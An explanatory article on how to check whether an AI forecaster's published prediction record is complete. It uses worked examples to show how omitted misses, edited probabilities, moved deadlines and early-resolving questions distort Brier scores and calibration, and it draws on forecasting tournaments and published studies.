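# How to check whether an AI forecaster's published prediction record is complete

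## What is a complete prediction record?

An AI forecaster's prediction record is the list of past forecasts that its developer cites as a reason to trust the next ones. Each forecast gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as a 30% chance that a government falls before June. The record is complete if it includes every forecast the forecaster made under a rule fixed in advance, each with its first probability and current status. Completeness matters because any forecaster can look accurate by showing only its successful forecasts.

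### One forecast, from question to score

In early 2026 Metaculus asked its competing bots whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement with the US securities regulator, a formal step towards selling shares to the public, before 15 March. The question names an event and a deadline. Metaculus also attaches resolution criteria, the fine print that settles beforehand what counts as a yes. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, put the general case in symbols. Let Z be the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), I_t the information available just before time t, and τ the date on which the question resolves. A forecast is then

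p = P(Z = 1 | I_t), with t < τ.

The inequality is easy to skim past, but it rules out any probability that someone states after the answer has come out.

Suppose a bot answers 20% in January. In mid-March, somebody checks the regulator's filings and records the resolution, which is the question's yes-or-no outcome under its stated criteria. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The bot scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 if the outcome is no and (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if it is yes. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 on every question. The Brier score of a whole record is the mean over its resolved forecasts.

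The score squares each error so that forecasters do best by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression in p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at p = q. But this only works if every forecast counts. A forecaster who could delete the wrong ones would do best by saying 0% or 100% every time, since every remaining forecast would then score a perfect zero.

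Makers of forecasting systems often quote a simpler number, the share of forecasts that were hits. A forecast is a hit if the outcome it gave more than 50% happened, and a miss otherwise. The bot gave a 20% chance that OpenAI would file, so it scores a hit if OpenAI does not file. A rival that said 49% would also score a hit, although its Brier score of 0.24 is barely better than the 0.25 it would get for saying 50%.

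### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A single forecast can't show this, because even a well-calibrated forecaster's 70% events sometimes don't happen. A reader has to group the forecasts by stated probability and count how many events in each group happened. Here is an invented record of 100 resolved forecasts.

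| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected if calibrated | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 6 | 30% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 14 | 70% |

The top three rows look fine. A calibrated forecaster who expects fourteen events could easily see thirteen by chance. The bottom row is a problem because, if events given a 90% chance really happened 90% of the time, a result of fourteen or fewer out of twenty would occur only about once in ninety tries. This forecaster is overconfident near the top of the scale, yet its Brier score over all 100 forecasts is 0.182, comfortably better than 0.25. The table and the Brier score measure different things, and both depend on which 100 forecasts were included.

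### Nine out of ten

The claim "9 of our 10 calls came true" is decent evidence of skill if the ten events were toss-ups and the forecaster named all ten before any of them resolved. Someone flipping a coin would get nine or more right with a probability of 11/1024, or about 1%.

Now suppose the forecaster made forty predictions on toss-ups, got twenty right, and published nine of the correct ones and one miss on its website. Its claim to be right nine times out of ten is still true of the published predictions, even though the forecaster has no skill.

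The boast can also mislead when the forecaster hides nothing. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive. If each of the ten events had a 99% chance of happening, a forecaster who always picked the likelier outcome would average 9.9 hits, so nine would be slightly below average.

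The reader needs to know how many forecasts were made and what rule produced them. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 essay, describes the extreme case of a financial pundit who keeps warning that something bad is brewing in the markets and takes credit after every sell-off. Nobody can list the occasions on which the warning failed, so nobody can calculate the pundit's success rate. The essay calls for pre-registered, unambiguous, numerical forecasts, and enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking. A large number of forecasts helps rule out flukes but does little against cherry-picking, because a forecaster can publish the best thousand out of ten thousand. To prevent cherry-picking, the forecaster has to set the rule before the outcomes are known.

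A good rule lets an outsider arrive at the same list as the forecaster. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) uses such a rule. Four AI models each forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, so anyone with a fixture list can work out that there should be 416 forecasts and look for gaps. An outsider can't check a list of "our most notable calls of the year" this way, because only the forecaster knows which calls it left out, and people tend to decide afterwards what was notable.

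The record also has to keep each forecast's first probability. Forecasters should revise their forecasts, and a bot's probability may rise from 20% in January to 97% on the day newspapers report a filing. A list of only final probabilities would make it look as if the bot had predicted the filing before the news came out. The record can include later revisions as long as they don't replace the original.

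Finally, each forecast needs exactly one status. The counts below describe an imaginary record of 200 forecasts.

| Status | Meaning | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The record gives an outcome, yes or no | 120 |
| Open | The deadline has not yet arrived | 50 |
| Overdue | The deadline has passed but the record gives no outcome | 18 |
| Void | The question closed without a yes or no, usually because its criteria proved unclear | 12 |

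Only the 120 resolved forecasts have a Brier score. The other 80 still belong in the record, and the four counts must add up to the number of forecasts the rule produced. Metaculus calls voided questions "annulled" and leaves them out when it compares bots with people.

Some forecasts will stay unresolved for years. For the Astral Codex Ten essay, its author asked a commercial AI forecaster from FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and it gave a 7% chance. That forecast stays open for fourteen years and may well end up void. The explanation that came with it noted that the country doesn't routinely track colds across the whole population, so a fall of more than half would be hard to prove.

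Coverage is the share of the questions a forecaster was due to answer that it did answer, and it is separate from completeness. In the spring 2026 Metaculus bot tournament, which had 297 scored questions, the winning bot answered 288 (97%). Two other bots, futuresearch and winstonBot, answered only 51 (17%) and 137 (46%), but their average scores were high enough for a place in the top five. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores instead of the average because a bot can get lucky on a few questions, so futuresearch finished 41st and winstonBot 21st. Neither bot necessarily hid anything, but a reader who saw only their averages would have been misled about how much evidence lay behind them.

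### Complete, calibrated, skilled

When people praise a forecasting record, they confuse the claims that it is complete, that the forecaster is calibrated, and that the forecaster is skilled. Skill means predicting more accurately on the same questions than a sensible alternative, such as a historical average, a market price or a panel of people.

A prediction record can be complete even if the forecasts are terrible. For example, a bot might forecast all 104 World Cup matches and give the favourite a 90% chance each time, when favourites win only six matches in ten. Nothing is missing from its record, but its Brier score on "the favourite wins" is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time.

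A forecaster can also easily be calibrated without being skilled. If it rains in a town on 24 days out of 80, a forecaster who knows the climate and says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21, but is useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella that day. Suppose a colleague says 90% on 20 of those mornings, and it rains on 18 of them. She says 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 6. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.09. The difference between the two scores measures her skill relative to the climate average, which a calibration table alone would not reveal.

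A forecaster who loses half her notebook is as skilled as before, but her record is incomplete. AI forecasting has a less clear-cut example. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026), a developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94m in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. This was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. Luck alone probably does not explain a profit that large, so it is some evidence of skill, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasting in general. A trader can skip every question except those where the price looks wrong, and never has to state a probability that someone could check for calibration. The result was also selected from all the accounts on the exchange, because it made the news for ranking sixth.

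A prediction record must be complete to count as evidence about the forecaster's calibration and skill, but completeness does not itself show good judgement.

### What an AI forecaster is

An AI forecaster is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with software that searches for information and turns the model's output into a probability. The simplest ones use a single prompt. Metaculus runs dozens of in-house bots on one prompt template, which contains the question, its background and resolution criteria, a summary of recent news and today's date. The template also includes instructions to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, and to end with a line in the form "Probability: ZZ%".

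More elaborate systems work in stages. The firm Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves current material, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then forecast separately, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final number.

People disagree about how good these systems are. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, on the institute's own ongoing test. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from a single round in 2024, a limitation the institute had itself listed. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, also for Good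 Judgment, added that the people and the newer models had never answered the same questions. Metaculus does give both sides the same questions. In spring 2026 its team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points in the humans' favour to 2.37 in the bots'. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, puts the summer gap at 0.26 points (p = 0.935), down from about 20 a year earlier, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, for the first time. By November Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* said that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. The Metaculus numbers better support saying that the two are too close to separate, and Telling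 the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter essay by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

In most of these contests, an organiser chose the questions and kept the forecasts. A company that publishes its own record does both itself, and with an AI forecaster it has far more freedom to choose what to show.

Part of the reason is cost. The forecast about colds took five minutes and $8. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to the Hindustan Times, so a thousand AI forecasts at $8 each would cost less than one of those. Few human teams could afford to make five thousand forecasts and leave them unpublished, but an AI company can make that many in an afternoon. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting start-up Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting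 on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems can write their own questions and then assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. When a system writes its own questions, there is no outside list to compare the record with.

A company can also ask the same system the same question many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one run might end at 35% and the next at 55%. Careful developers average the runs, and the bot that won the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament aggregates several. But a company that saved both runs separately would have a forecast on the right side of 50% whether or not the event happened. It could also clear the system's memory and rerun it on questions whose answers are already public. Developers routinely run these backtests to improve their bots, but the results do not belong in a record of forecasts.

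A record under one name can cover more than one forecaster. Cassi, for example, refined its system between January and July 2026 without changing its name. Companies also enter several bots at once. Preseen's bots Atlas and Chestnut finished second and fifth in the spring bot tournament, but by July Chestnut was in about fortieth place in the summer Metaculus Cup. Metaculus's public leaderboards show both of Chestnut's results, whereas a company can remove a weak bot and its forecasts from its own website.

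For an AI forecaster, the rule behind a complete record has to specify which versions it covers and which run of each version counts as the forecast. Otherwise, a developer could retire the versions that did badly and publish only the record of one that may have done well by luck. If a hundred versions each answer ten toss-up questions by flipping a coin, the chance that at least one gets nine or more right is about 66%.

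## How do failures drop out of a record, and how does that change its scores?

A developer can make a forecasting record look better than it is without recording any outcome falsely, if misses reach the public less often than hits. This happens in six main ways, shown here with invented examples.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Never published | A company makes 200 forecasts in private and posts 90 of them once the outcomes are in. |
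| Deleted | A bot posts a forecast for each side in a cup final and removes the wrong one after the match. |
| Probability edited later | A bot gives a bill a 30% chance of passing, then 85% on the morning of the vote, and the website keeps only the 85%. |
| Deadline moved | A bot predicts that two firms will merge by 30 June, they merge in August, and the developer changes the deadline to 30 September. |
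| Hits counted twice | A correct election call appears under "Politics" and again under "Europe", and both entries enter the total. |
| Start and end dates chosen afterwards | A bot gets 4 of 10 calls right in January and 8 of 10 in both February and March, so its developer starts the record on 1 February. |

A famous human example of deletion comes from the 2014 World Cup final, when a Twitter account that accused FIFA of fixing the match seemed to have predicted how the game would go, including Mario Götze's winning goal in extra time. Maloy (2014), in *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud*, relayed a method for faking this: guess every possible outcome from a locked account, which the public can't see, delete the wrong guesses, then unlock the account. According to International Business Times' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots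 Reveal*, the timestamps on the surviving posts made the account look prophetic. Although a timestamp can prove when somebody wrote a forecast, it doesn't reveal how many other forecasts were deleted.

The public materials for Orcetra, which began as an AI forecasting system for the prediction market Polymarket, once stated that it beat the market 70% of the time over roughly two thousand predictions. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) reviewed the claims of this project, which was their own, and could not find the individual predictions in its code repository or the repository's history. They did find two small evaluations, of 15 and 29 events, in which the system beat the market on 6.7% and 37.9% of events. They concluded that readers should treat the 70% as unsupported. Without the predictions, nobody can tell whether that figure came from selection, a mistake, or a good run.

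World Monitor publishes AI forecasts about geopolitics and economics. In July, its founder promised in *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (Habib, 2026) that scored forecasts would keep their original probabilities forever. In October he added that an audit had found two errors in the scoring software. It had used a later probability instead of the first published one for some forecasts, and it had counted some forecasts more than once. He withdrew the figures but did not say whether the errors had helped or hurt the score. His July post also described a less noticeable trick, which is to let misses expire without recording an outcome.

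### Which gaps can be innocent?

Ordinary software faults can delete forecasts, overwrite probabilities and duplicate entries. The best-documented case involves stock analysts. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, 2009) compared seven downloads, taken between 2000 and 2007, of I/B/E/S, a commercial database of analysts' "buy", "hold" and "sell" recommendations. Between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matched records changed from one download to the next, although the history should have stayed the same. Across all the downloads, it found 131,413 deletions and 15,828 altered recommendations.

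The vendor, Thomson Financial, blamed its data handling. The database used a table to translate each broker's wording, such as "market perform", into a five-point scale. When a broker changed its wording, clerks sometimes overwrote the old entry, and the software then left out the earlier recommendations it could no longer translate. One broker lost all 1,716 of its "market perform" recommendations this way in September 2001 and got them back in November 2002. Most of the alterations, however, occurred because brokers had adopted new rating scales and asked Thomson to restate their old recommendations to match.

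Even if the changes were all accidental, they fell disproportionately on bold recommendations, meaning those far from the consensus. They also distorted measures of skill, though not always in the analysts' favour. In the 2002 download, the gap in later performance between analysts with the best and worst past results was about a fifth larger than in the corrected data, so stock-picking skill looked more persistent than it was. But the 2004 download understated the average three-day return around an upgrade, giving 2.30% instead of the corrected 3.02%.

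Some of the other ways failures drop out of a record can also be innocent. A developer may never have meant to publish its test runs. It may move a deadline to correct a typo, which is harmless if the outcome is still unknown and the original deadline stays visible. Choosing which dates the record covers after seeing the results is hard to excuse, but a developer can reasonably start a new record when it launches a new version, provided it announces the date in advance.

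The distortion depends on whether hits and misses go missing at the same rate, not on motive, and the rates can differ even when everyone is honest. For instance, an event can happen long before its deadline, but a forecaster usually has to wait until the deadline to learn that it didn't happen. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows that accurate forecasts therefore look too low if an evaluator scores only the outcomes known early.

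### The size of the distortion

Let a be the share of hits that reaches the published record and b the share of misses. Take N forecasts that each gave the favoured side a probability p, and suppose for now that the forecaster is calibrated. There will be about Np hits and N(1 − p) misses, of which the public sees aNp hits and bN(1 − p) misses. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a published forecast came true:

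published odds = p/(1 − p) × a/b

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

published log-odds = log[p/(1 − p)] + log(a/b)

Log-odds are another way to write a probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has log-odds of about 2.2, and 10% has log-odds of about −2.2. On this scale, omission adds the same constant, log(a/b), to every forecast. If hits and misses drop out at equal rates, a/b is 1 and the constant is 0, so the record gets shorter but not systematically better. If the forecaster isn't calibrated, the formula still works with the true frequency in place of p.

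Medical statisticians know this result from case-control studies, in which researchers recruit people with a rare disease separately from people without it. The sick therefore make up a far larger share of the study than of the population. *Combining case-control studies for identifiability and efficiency improvement in logistic regression* (2021) credits Prentice and Pyke (1979) with showing that logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, still correctly estimates how much each risk factor changes the log-odds of disease. Only the intercept, the constant term in the model, is wrong. In a forecasting record, a hit corresponds to the disease and the stated probability to the risk factor.

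Here is what the constant does to a calibrated forecaster's record if every hit appears but half, or three quarters, of the misses don't.

| Stated probability of the favoured side | Share that came true, all forecasts | Half of misses missing | Three quarters of misses missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 97% |

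The gap in percentage points narrows towards the bottom of the table because the figures there are closer to 100%, but the shift in log-odds is 0.69 in every row of the third column and 1.39 in every row of the fourth.

Most calibration tables list the probability of "yes" instead of the probability of the favoured side. In those tables, leaving out a calibrated forecaster's misses makes events above 50% seem to happen more often than stated, and events below 50% less often. Suppose the forecaster gives 100 events a 30% chance, and 30 of them happen. Those 30 are the misses, because the forecaster favoured "no". If half of them are left out, the table shows 15 of 85 events happening, or 18%.

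Only the ratio a/b affects these percentages. A developer who publishes everything but counts each hit twice has an a of 2 and a b of 1, which produces the same hit rates as hiding half the misses. Moving a deadline to turn a miss into a hit raises the hit rate more than deleting the miss does. With 70 hits and 30 misses, deleting 15 misses raises the hit rate to 82%, whereas turning those 15 into hits raises it to 85%. Editing a probability can improve a score even when the forecast was already a hit. Changing 70% to 95% after the event has happened cuts the Brier score for that forecast from 0.09 to 0.0025.

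### A good forecaster can look timid

Suppose a calibrated forecaster makes 100 forecasts at 70%. It gets 70 hits and 30 misses, and drops half of the misses. The published record has 85 forecasts, of which 70 came true, or 82%. Each hit scores 0.09 and each miss 0.49, so the Brier score of the complete record is

(70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49)/100 = 0.21,

and the published one is

(70 × 0.09 + 15 × 0.49)/85 = 0.16.

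With failures missing, the forecaster looks more accurate than it is, but also underconfident, because events it gave a 70% chance happened 82% of the time in the remaining record. A reader might mistakenly treat its next 70% forecast as 82%.

Publishing more forecasts doesn't correct the bias from omitted failures. For 70 correct out of 85 published forecasts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 90%, which already excludes the true figure of 70%. With ten thousand forecasts and the same rate of omission, the interval would narrow around 82%. *Of Forking Paths and Tied Hands* (Kasy, 2021) lists the same problem among the effects of selective publication in academic research, where confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

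Dropping a miss nearly always improves a record's Brier score. Every miss scores worse than 0.25, so removing one improves any record that averages 0.25 or better.

Dropping misses also rewards exaggerated forecasts. If half of its misses are sure to be dropped, the forecaster above can improve its published score by reporting 82% when its actual estimate is 70%. Its published Brier score falls from 0.161 to 0.145, and its published record becomes perfectly calibrated. Its score over all 100 forecasts, however, worsens from 0.21 to 0.225.

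*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates a related effect with simulated forecasts of a number. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another, called the extremist, added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all 10,000 cases, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But over only the cases with the highest outcomes, roughly the top 5%, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. The paper is about the public's habit of judging forecasters only after a disaster, which selects cases by how extreme the outcome was, whereas dropping failures selects them by whether the forecast was right. Either kind of selection can make a worse forecaster score better than a good one.

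Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales to show how selecting cases by outcome distorts an evaluation. If a manager looks only at items that sold nothing that day, every forecast will seem too high, because no forecast of average sales can be below zero. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast instead, as a calibration table does. This is good advice for someone who has all the forecasts, but it can't correct a published table if forecasts were left out because of their outcomes.

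### A bad forecaster can look perfect

An overconfident forecaster might make 100 forecasts at 80% and get only 60 right. If it publishes all 60 hits but only 15 of its 40 misses, the public sees 75 forecasts, of which 60 came true. That is a hit rate of exactly 80%, matching the stated probability.

A hit at 80% scores 0.04 and a miss scores 0.64, so the published Brier score is

(60 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.64)/75 = 0.16.

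The score for the complete record is

(60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64)/100 = 0.28,

which is worse than saying 50% every time.

The formula shows why the calibration comes out exactly right. The true odds of a hit were 60 to 40, or 1.5. The forecaster published every hit and 37.5% of the misses, so a/b is 1/0.375, or about 2.67. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.67 gives odds of 4, or a probability of 80%. Dropping misses raises the published hit rate, so it can offset overconfidence. For any degree of overconfidence at a given probability, some rate of dropping misses hides it completely, as long as the forecaster has at least some hits.

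Omission can make a bad forecaster's record look perfectly calibrated. The 75 published forecasts have the same probabilities, number of hits and score as a complete record from a forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. *Regression for partially observed variables and nonparametric quantiles of conditional probabilities* (2007) makes the general point that, with this kind of sampling, the selected data alone can't separate the true probability from the rates at which hits and misses are selected. A customer who trusts the published record will expect future 80% forecasts to be wrong one time in five, but they will be wrong two times in five.

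The calibrated forecaster and this one both have a published Brier score of 0.16, although their true scores are 0.21 and 0.28. The worse forecaster also looks better calibrated in its published record.

A reader who knew the selection rates could easily correct for them. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, describes the standard method for surveys that deliberately sample some groups more heavily than others, which is to weight each sampled case by one over its probability of entering the sample. Here each published miss would count as 1/0.375, or about 2.67, misses, so the 15 published misses would represent the original 40. But survey researchers know these probabilities because they designed the sample. A reader of a company's website doesn't know b and can't calculate it from the 15 published misses.

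However, dropping the same share of misses at every probability won't usually make the whole calibration table look right. Suppose 55% of the same forecaster's 60% forecasts come true. If it again publishes every hit and 37.5% of the misses, about 77% of the published ones will have come true. Its 80% forecasts would then look perfectly calibrated, but its 60% forecasts would look far too low. To make both look right, it would have to drop a different share of the misses from each group.

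### When only the most confident misses disappear

The constant shift depends on the assumption that, once the outcome is known, nothing else affects selection. *MMIL* (2024), a paper on identifying cells associated with disease, states this assumption in its proof of the same formula. For a forecasting record, a miss at 90% must be as likely to appear as a miss at 60%.

A developer who hides failures has good reason to hide the confident ones first, which would break that assumption. A miss at 90% adds 0.81 to the total Brier penalty, while a miss at 60% adds only 0.36, and confident misses are also more embarrassing. If b depends on the stated probability p, the shift becomes log[a/b(p)], which can be zero for cautious forecasts and large for confident ones.

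Consider a forecaster with 100 forecasts at each of 60%, 70% and 90%. It is calibrated at 60% and 70% but overconfident at 90%, where only 72 forecasts come true. Someone who wants to drop 20 of its 98 misses could spread the deletions across the record, taking 8 from the 60% group and 6 from each of the others, or take all 20 from the 90% group.

| Stated probability of the favoured side | Complete record | 20 misses dropped across the record | 20 misses dropped at 90% only |
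|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 92 (65%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| 70% | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 94 (74%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| 90% | 72 of 100 (72%) | 72 of 94 (77%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Brier score | 0.228 | 0.206 | 0.186 |

Spreading the deletions across confidence levels makes the forecaster look slightly underconfident at 60% and 70% but leaves it clearly overconfident at 90%. Deleting only from the highest confidence level makes the record perfectly calibrated at every level and improves the Brier score by nearly twice as much as spreading the deletions does. The developer has to hide only 20 of the 300 forecasts, about 7%.

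This works so well because the forecaster dropped misses from the same probability range where it was overconfident. If its 90% forecasts had been calibrated, with 90 hits and 10 misses, dropping five misses would leave 90 hits out of 95. The forecaster would then look slightly underconfident at 90% and accurate elsewhere, which few readers would find suspicious. Dropping all ten would leave 90 hits out of 90, a run that an honest forecaster with a true 90% hit rate would produce about once in 13,000 tries.

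## What do unresolved and voided forecasts do to a record?

Open, overdue and void forecasts can stay on the published list, but they don't count towards the Brier score. Their missing outcomes often differ from the known ones, even when the forecaster is honest, because some answers arrive sooner than others. Leaving these forecasts out can therefore bias the score as well as make it less precise.

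### Yes can come early, but no has to wait

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question on whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. It can resolve yes as soon as somebody lands, but it can't resolve no until 2030 begins. Among questions of this type whose deadlines haven't passed, all the resolved ones will therefore have resolved yes.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 20% chance in January 2026. Half the events have a deadline at the end of 2026. The other half have until the end of 2030 and are equally likely to happen in any of the five years. A year later, the first 100 questions have all resolved, 20 yes and 80 no. Four of the events with the 2030 deadline have also happened, and the other 96 questions remain open. Of the 104 resolved questions, 24 are yes, or 23%, and the Brier score is 0.178. Once every deadline has passed, the share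 of yeses should be 20% and the score 0.16.

If she had correctly given all 200 events an 80% chance, the early answers would have improved her record. After a year it would have 96 yeses out of 116, or 83%, and a Brier score of 0.143 instead of 0.16. Early resolution makes forecasters who doubt that things will happen look worse, and makes those who expect them to happen look better, even when they are badly wrong. If a forecaster gives 80% to a hundred five-year events whose real chance is 40%, about eight will happen in the first year, and the record will then show eight hits and no misses.

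This matters because real forecasters seem to overestimate the chance of a yes, and early yes resolutions partly hide that error. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found a significant tendency to overestimate in its analysis of Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people log their own predictions.

The wording of a question can reverse the pattern, because questions are answered early when something changes, and a change can make the answer no. Metaculus once asked whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021, and the answer was no before the deadline because the rate fell below 5%.

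### How large is the bias?

In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Niklas Lehmann measured how unresolved forecasts bias a calibration curve, first with simulated data. He generated 100,000 independent events, each with a random deadline, and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline, but not whether it would. He then drew the forecaster's calibration curve at ten evenly spaced times, using only the outcomes known at each time. The forecaster looked calibrated only at the tenth, when every deadline had passed. Before that, events seemed to happen more often than forecast.

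For real data, Lehmann took every resolved yes-or-no question on Metaculus as of August 2024, which gave him 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events. Only 35 of the events, or 1.7%, had deadlines after he collected the data. One question gave the Taliban until September 2026 to capture the presidential palace in Kabul, which they did in 2021. Because all 35 events resolved yes, including them raised the frequency of yeses, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points (p < 0.01).

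A shift of 1.47 points is small compared with the distortions that deliberate omission can produce, but Metaculus had been running for years and most of its resolved questions had reached their deadlines. The shift could be larger for a new forecaster with many long-dated questions, because a much larger share of its resolved questions resolved before their deadlines.

### Scoring only the forecasts that are due

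To correct this, the evaluator should score only questions whose original deadline has passed, including those that resolved early. In the example with 200 events, that leaves the 100 short-dated forecasts, which give the correct frequency of 20% and score of 0.16. A web page that lists "all forecasts resolved in 2026" filters by the date of the answer instead of the deadline, so it will include too many unlikely events that happened.

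This remedy discards four known outcomes in the example, and it can require a long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. It gave one area less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and in 2019 the Ridgecrest earthquakes struck there with magnitudes up to 7.1. Someone who scored only the earthquakes so far would conclude that the Survey had underestimated the danger, but a fair test of the forecasts as published has to wait until 2038. AI developers can rarely wait that long, because they replace their systems every few months. The remedy will often leave them with a record of short-range forecasts, which is weak evidence about long-range ones.

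Lehmann prefers that forecasters state how the probability is spread over time. A forecaster could publish 4% by the end of 2026, 8% by the end of 2027, and so on, instead of only 20% by the end of 2030. Each figure would then fall due on its own date. But because all five forecasts would be about the same event, they would provide less evidence than five forecasts about unrelated events.

Charles Dillon used probabilities of this kind in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities. Seven of Metaculus's 41 questions about when an AI milestone would arrive had resolved. Six of those seven milestones arrived earlier than forecasters expected, and five arrived before the date by which forecasters had given them only a 25% chance of arriving. Judging by those seven alone, forecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress.

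Dillon then counted the unresolved questions too. For each of the 41, he checked how likely the forecasters had thought it was to have resolved by then.

| Forecast chance of resolving by the date of the check | Questions | Had resolved |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |

Even at the low end of each range, the first three rows imply that between five and six questions should have resolved, and four did. The forecasters had, if anything, expected progress too soon. Dillon put little weight on this because the sample was small and one question in the top row perhaps should have resolved yes. But including the open questions reversed the apparent direction of the error.

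### Contests and backtests

Early resolution can also give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. A forecaster who knew that the Moon question could resolve early only as yes might say nearly 100% at first and lower the number as 2030 approached. Metaculus discourages this by averaging scores over the whole planned life of a question and counting the time after an early answer as zero. On its baseline scale, a forecaster who says 90% from the start earns 85 points if the question runs its full length and resolves yes, but about 21 if it was planned to run for four years and resolves yes after one. Forecasters complain about these small scores, but the rule stops them from gaining points by exaggerating early.

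GJ Open, Good Judgment's public forecasting site, handles the problem less well in its contests. According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a contest can include questions that end after the contest does. If such a question resolves in time, usually because the event happened, it counts towards the ranking. Otherwise, GJ Open moves it to a later contest. A question about whether something will happen can therefore count towards the first ranking only if the answer is yes, so the best forecast for that ranking is 100%. Forecasters who correctly doubted the event get credit in the later contest.

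The bias works differently in a backtest, where the outcomes are already known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares the tester to a time traveller. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and promises to score the answer immediately, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could yet know it was no. A system that has the date of the backtest can use the same deduction to answer correctly without forecasting.

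Paleka and colleagues looked for questions that resolved early in published test sets. Halawi and colleagues assembled one set in 2024 from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 3.8% of these resolved early. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In a set from Tao and colleagues (2025), the share was at least 10%.

If a system has a Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions and gets the giveaways exactly right, its overall score improves to 0.18 when giveaways make up 10% of the questions, and to about 0.192 when they make up 3.8%. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.155 for the smaller GPT-5 Mini in a test by FutureSearch, a difference smaller than either gain. These percentages count the questions a system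 could exploit, so they don't show that any system did.

When a question resolves yes before its deadline, it counts against a forecaster who thought the event unlikely in a live record, but it can give a forecaster an unearned point in a backtest. Both problems have the same solution, which is to use only questions for which the tester could by now have confirmed any possible answer. Paleka and colleagues recommend this, and they accept that it leaves fewer questions in a field that already has too few.

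### Overdue forecasts

Filtering by deadline does not help with overdue forecasts, because they still have no recorded outcome. Some are overdue only because nobody got round to resolving them. After Dillon published his analysis, the person who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions told him that he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but he had not done so eighteen months later.

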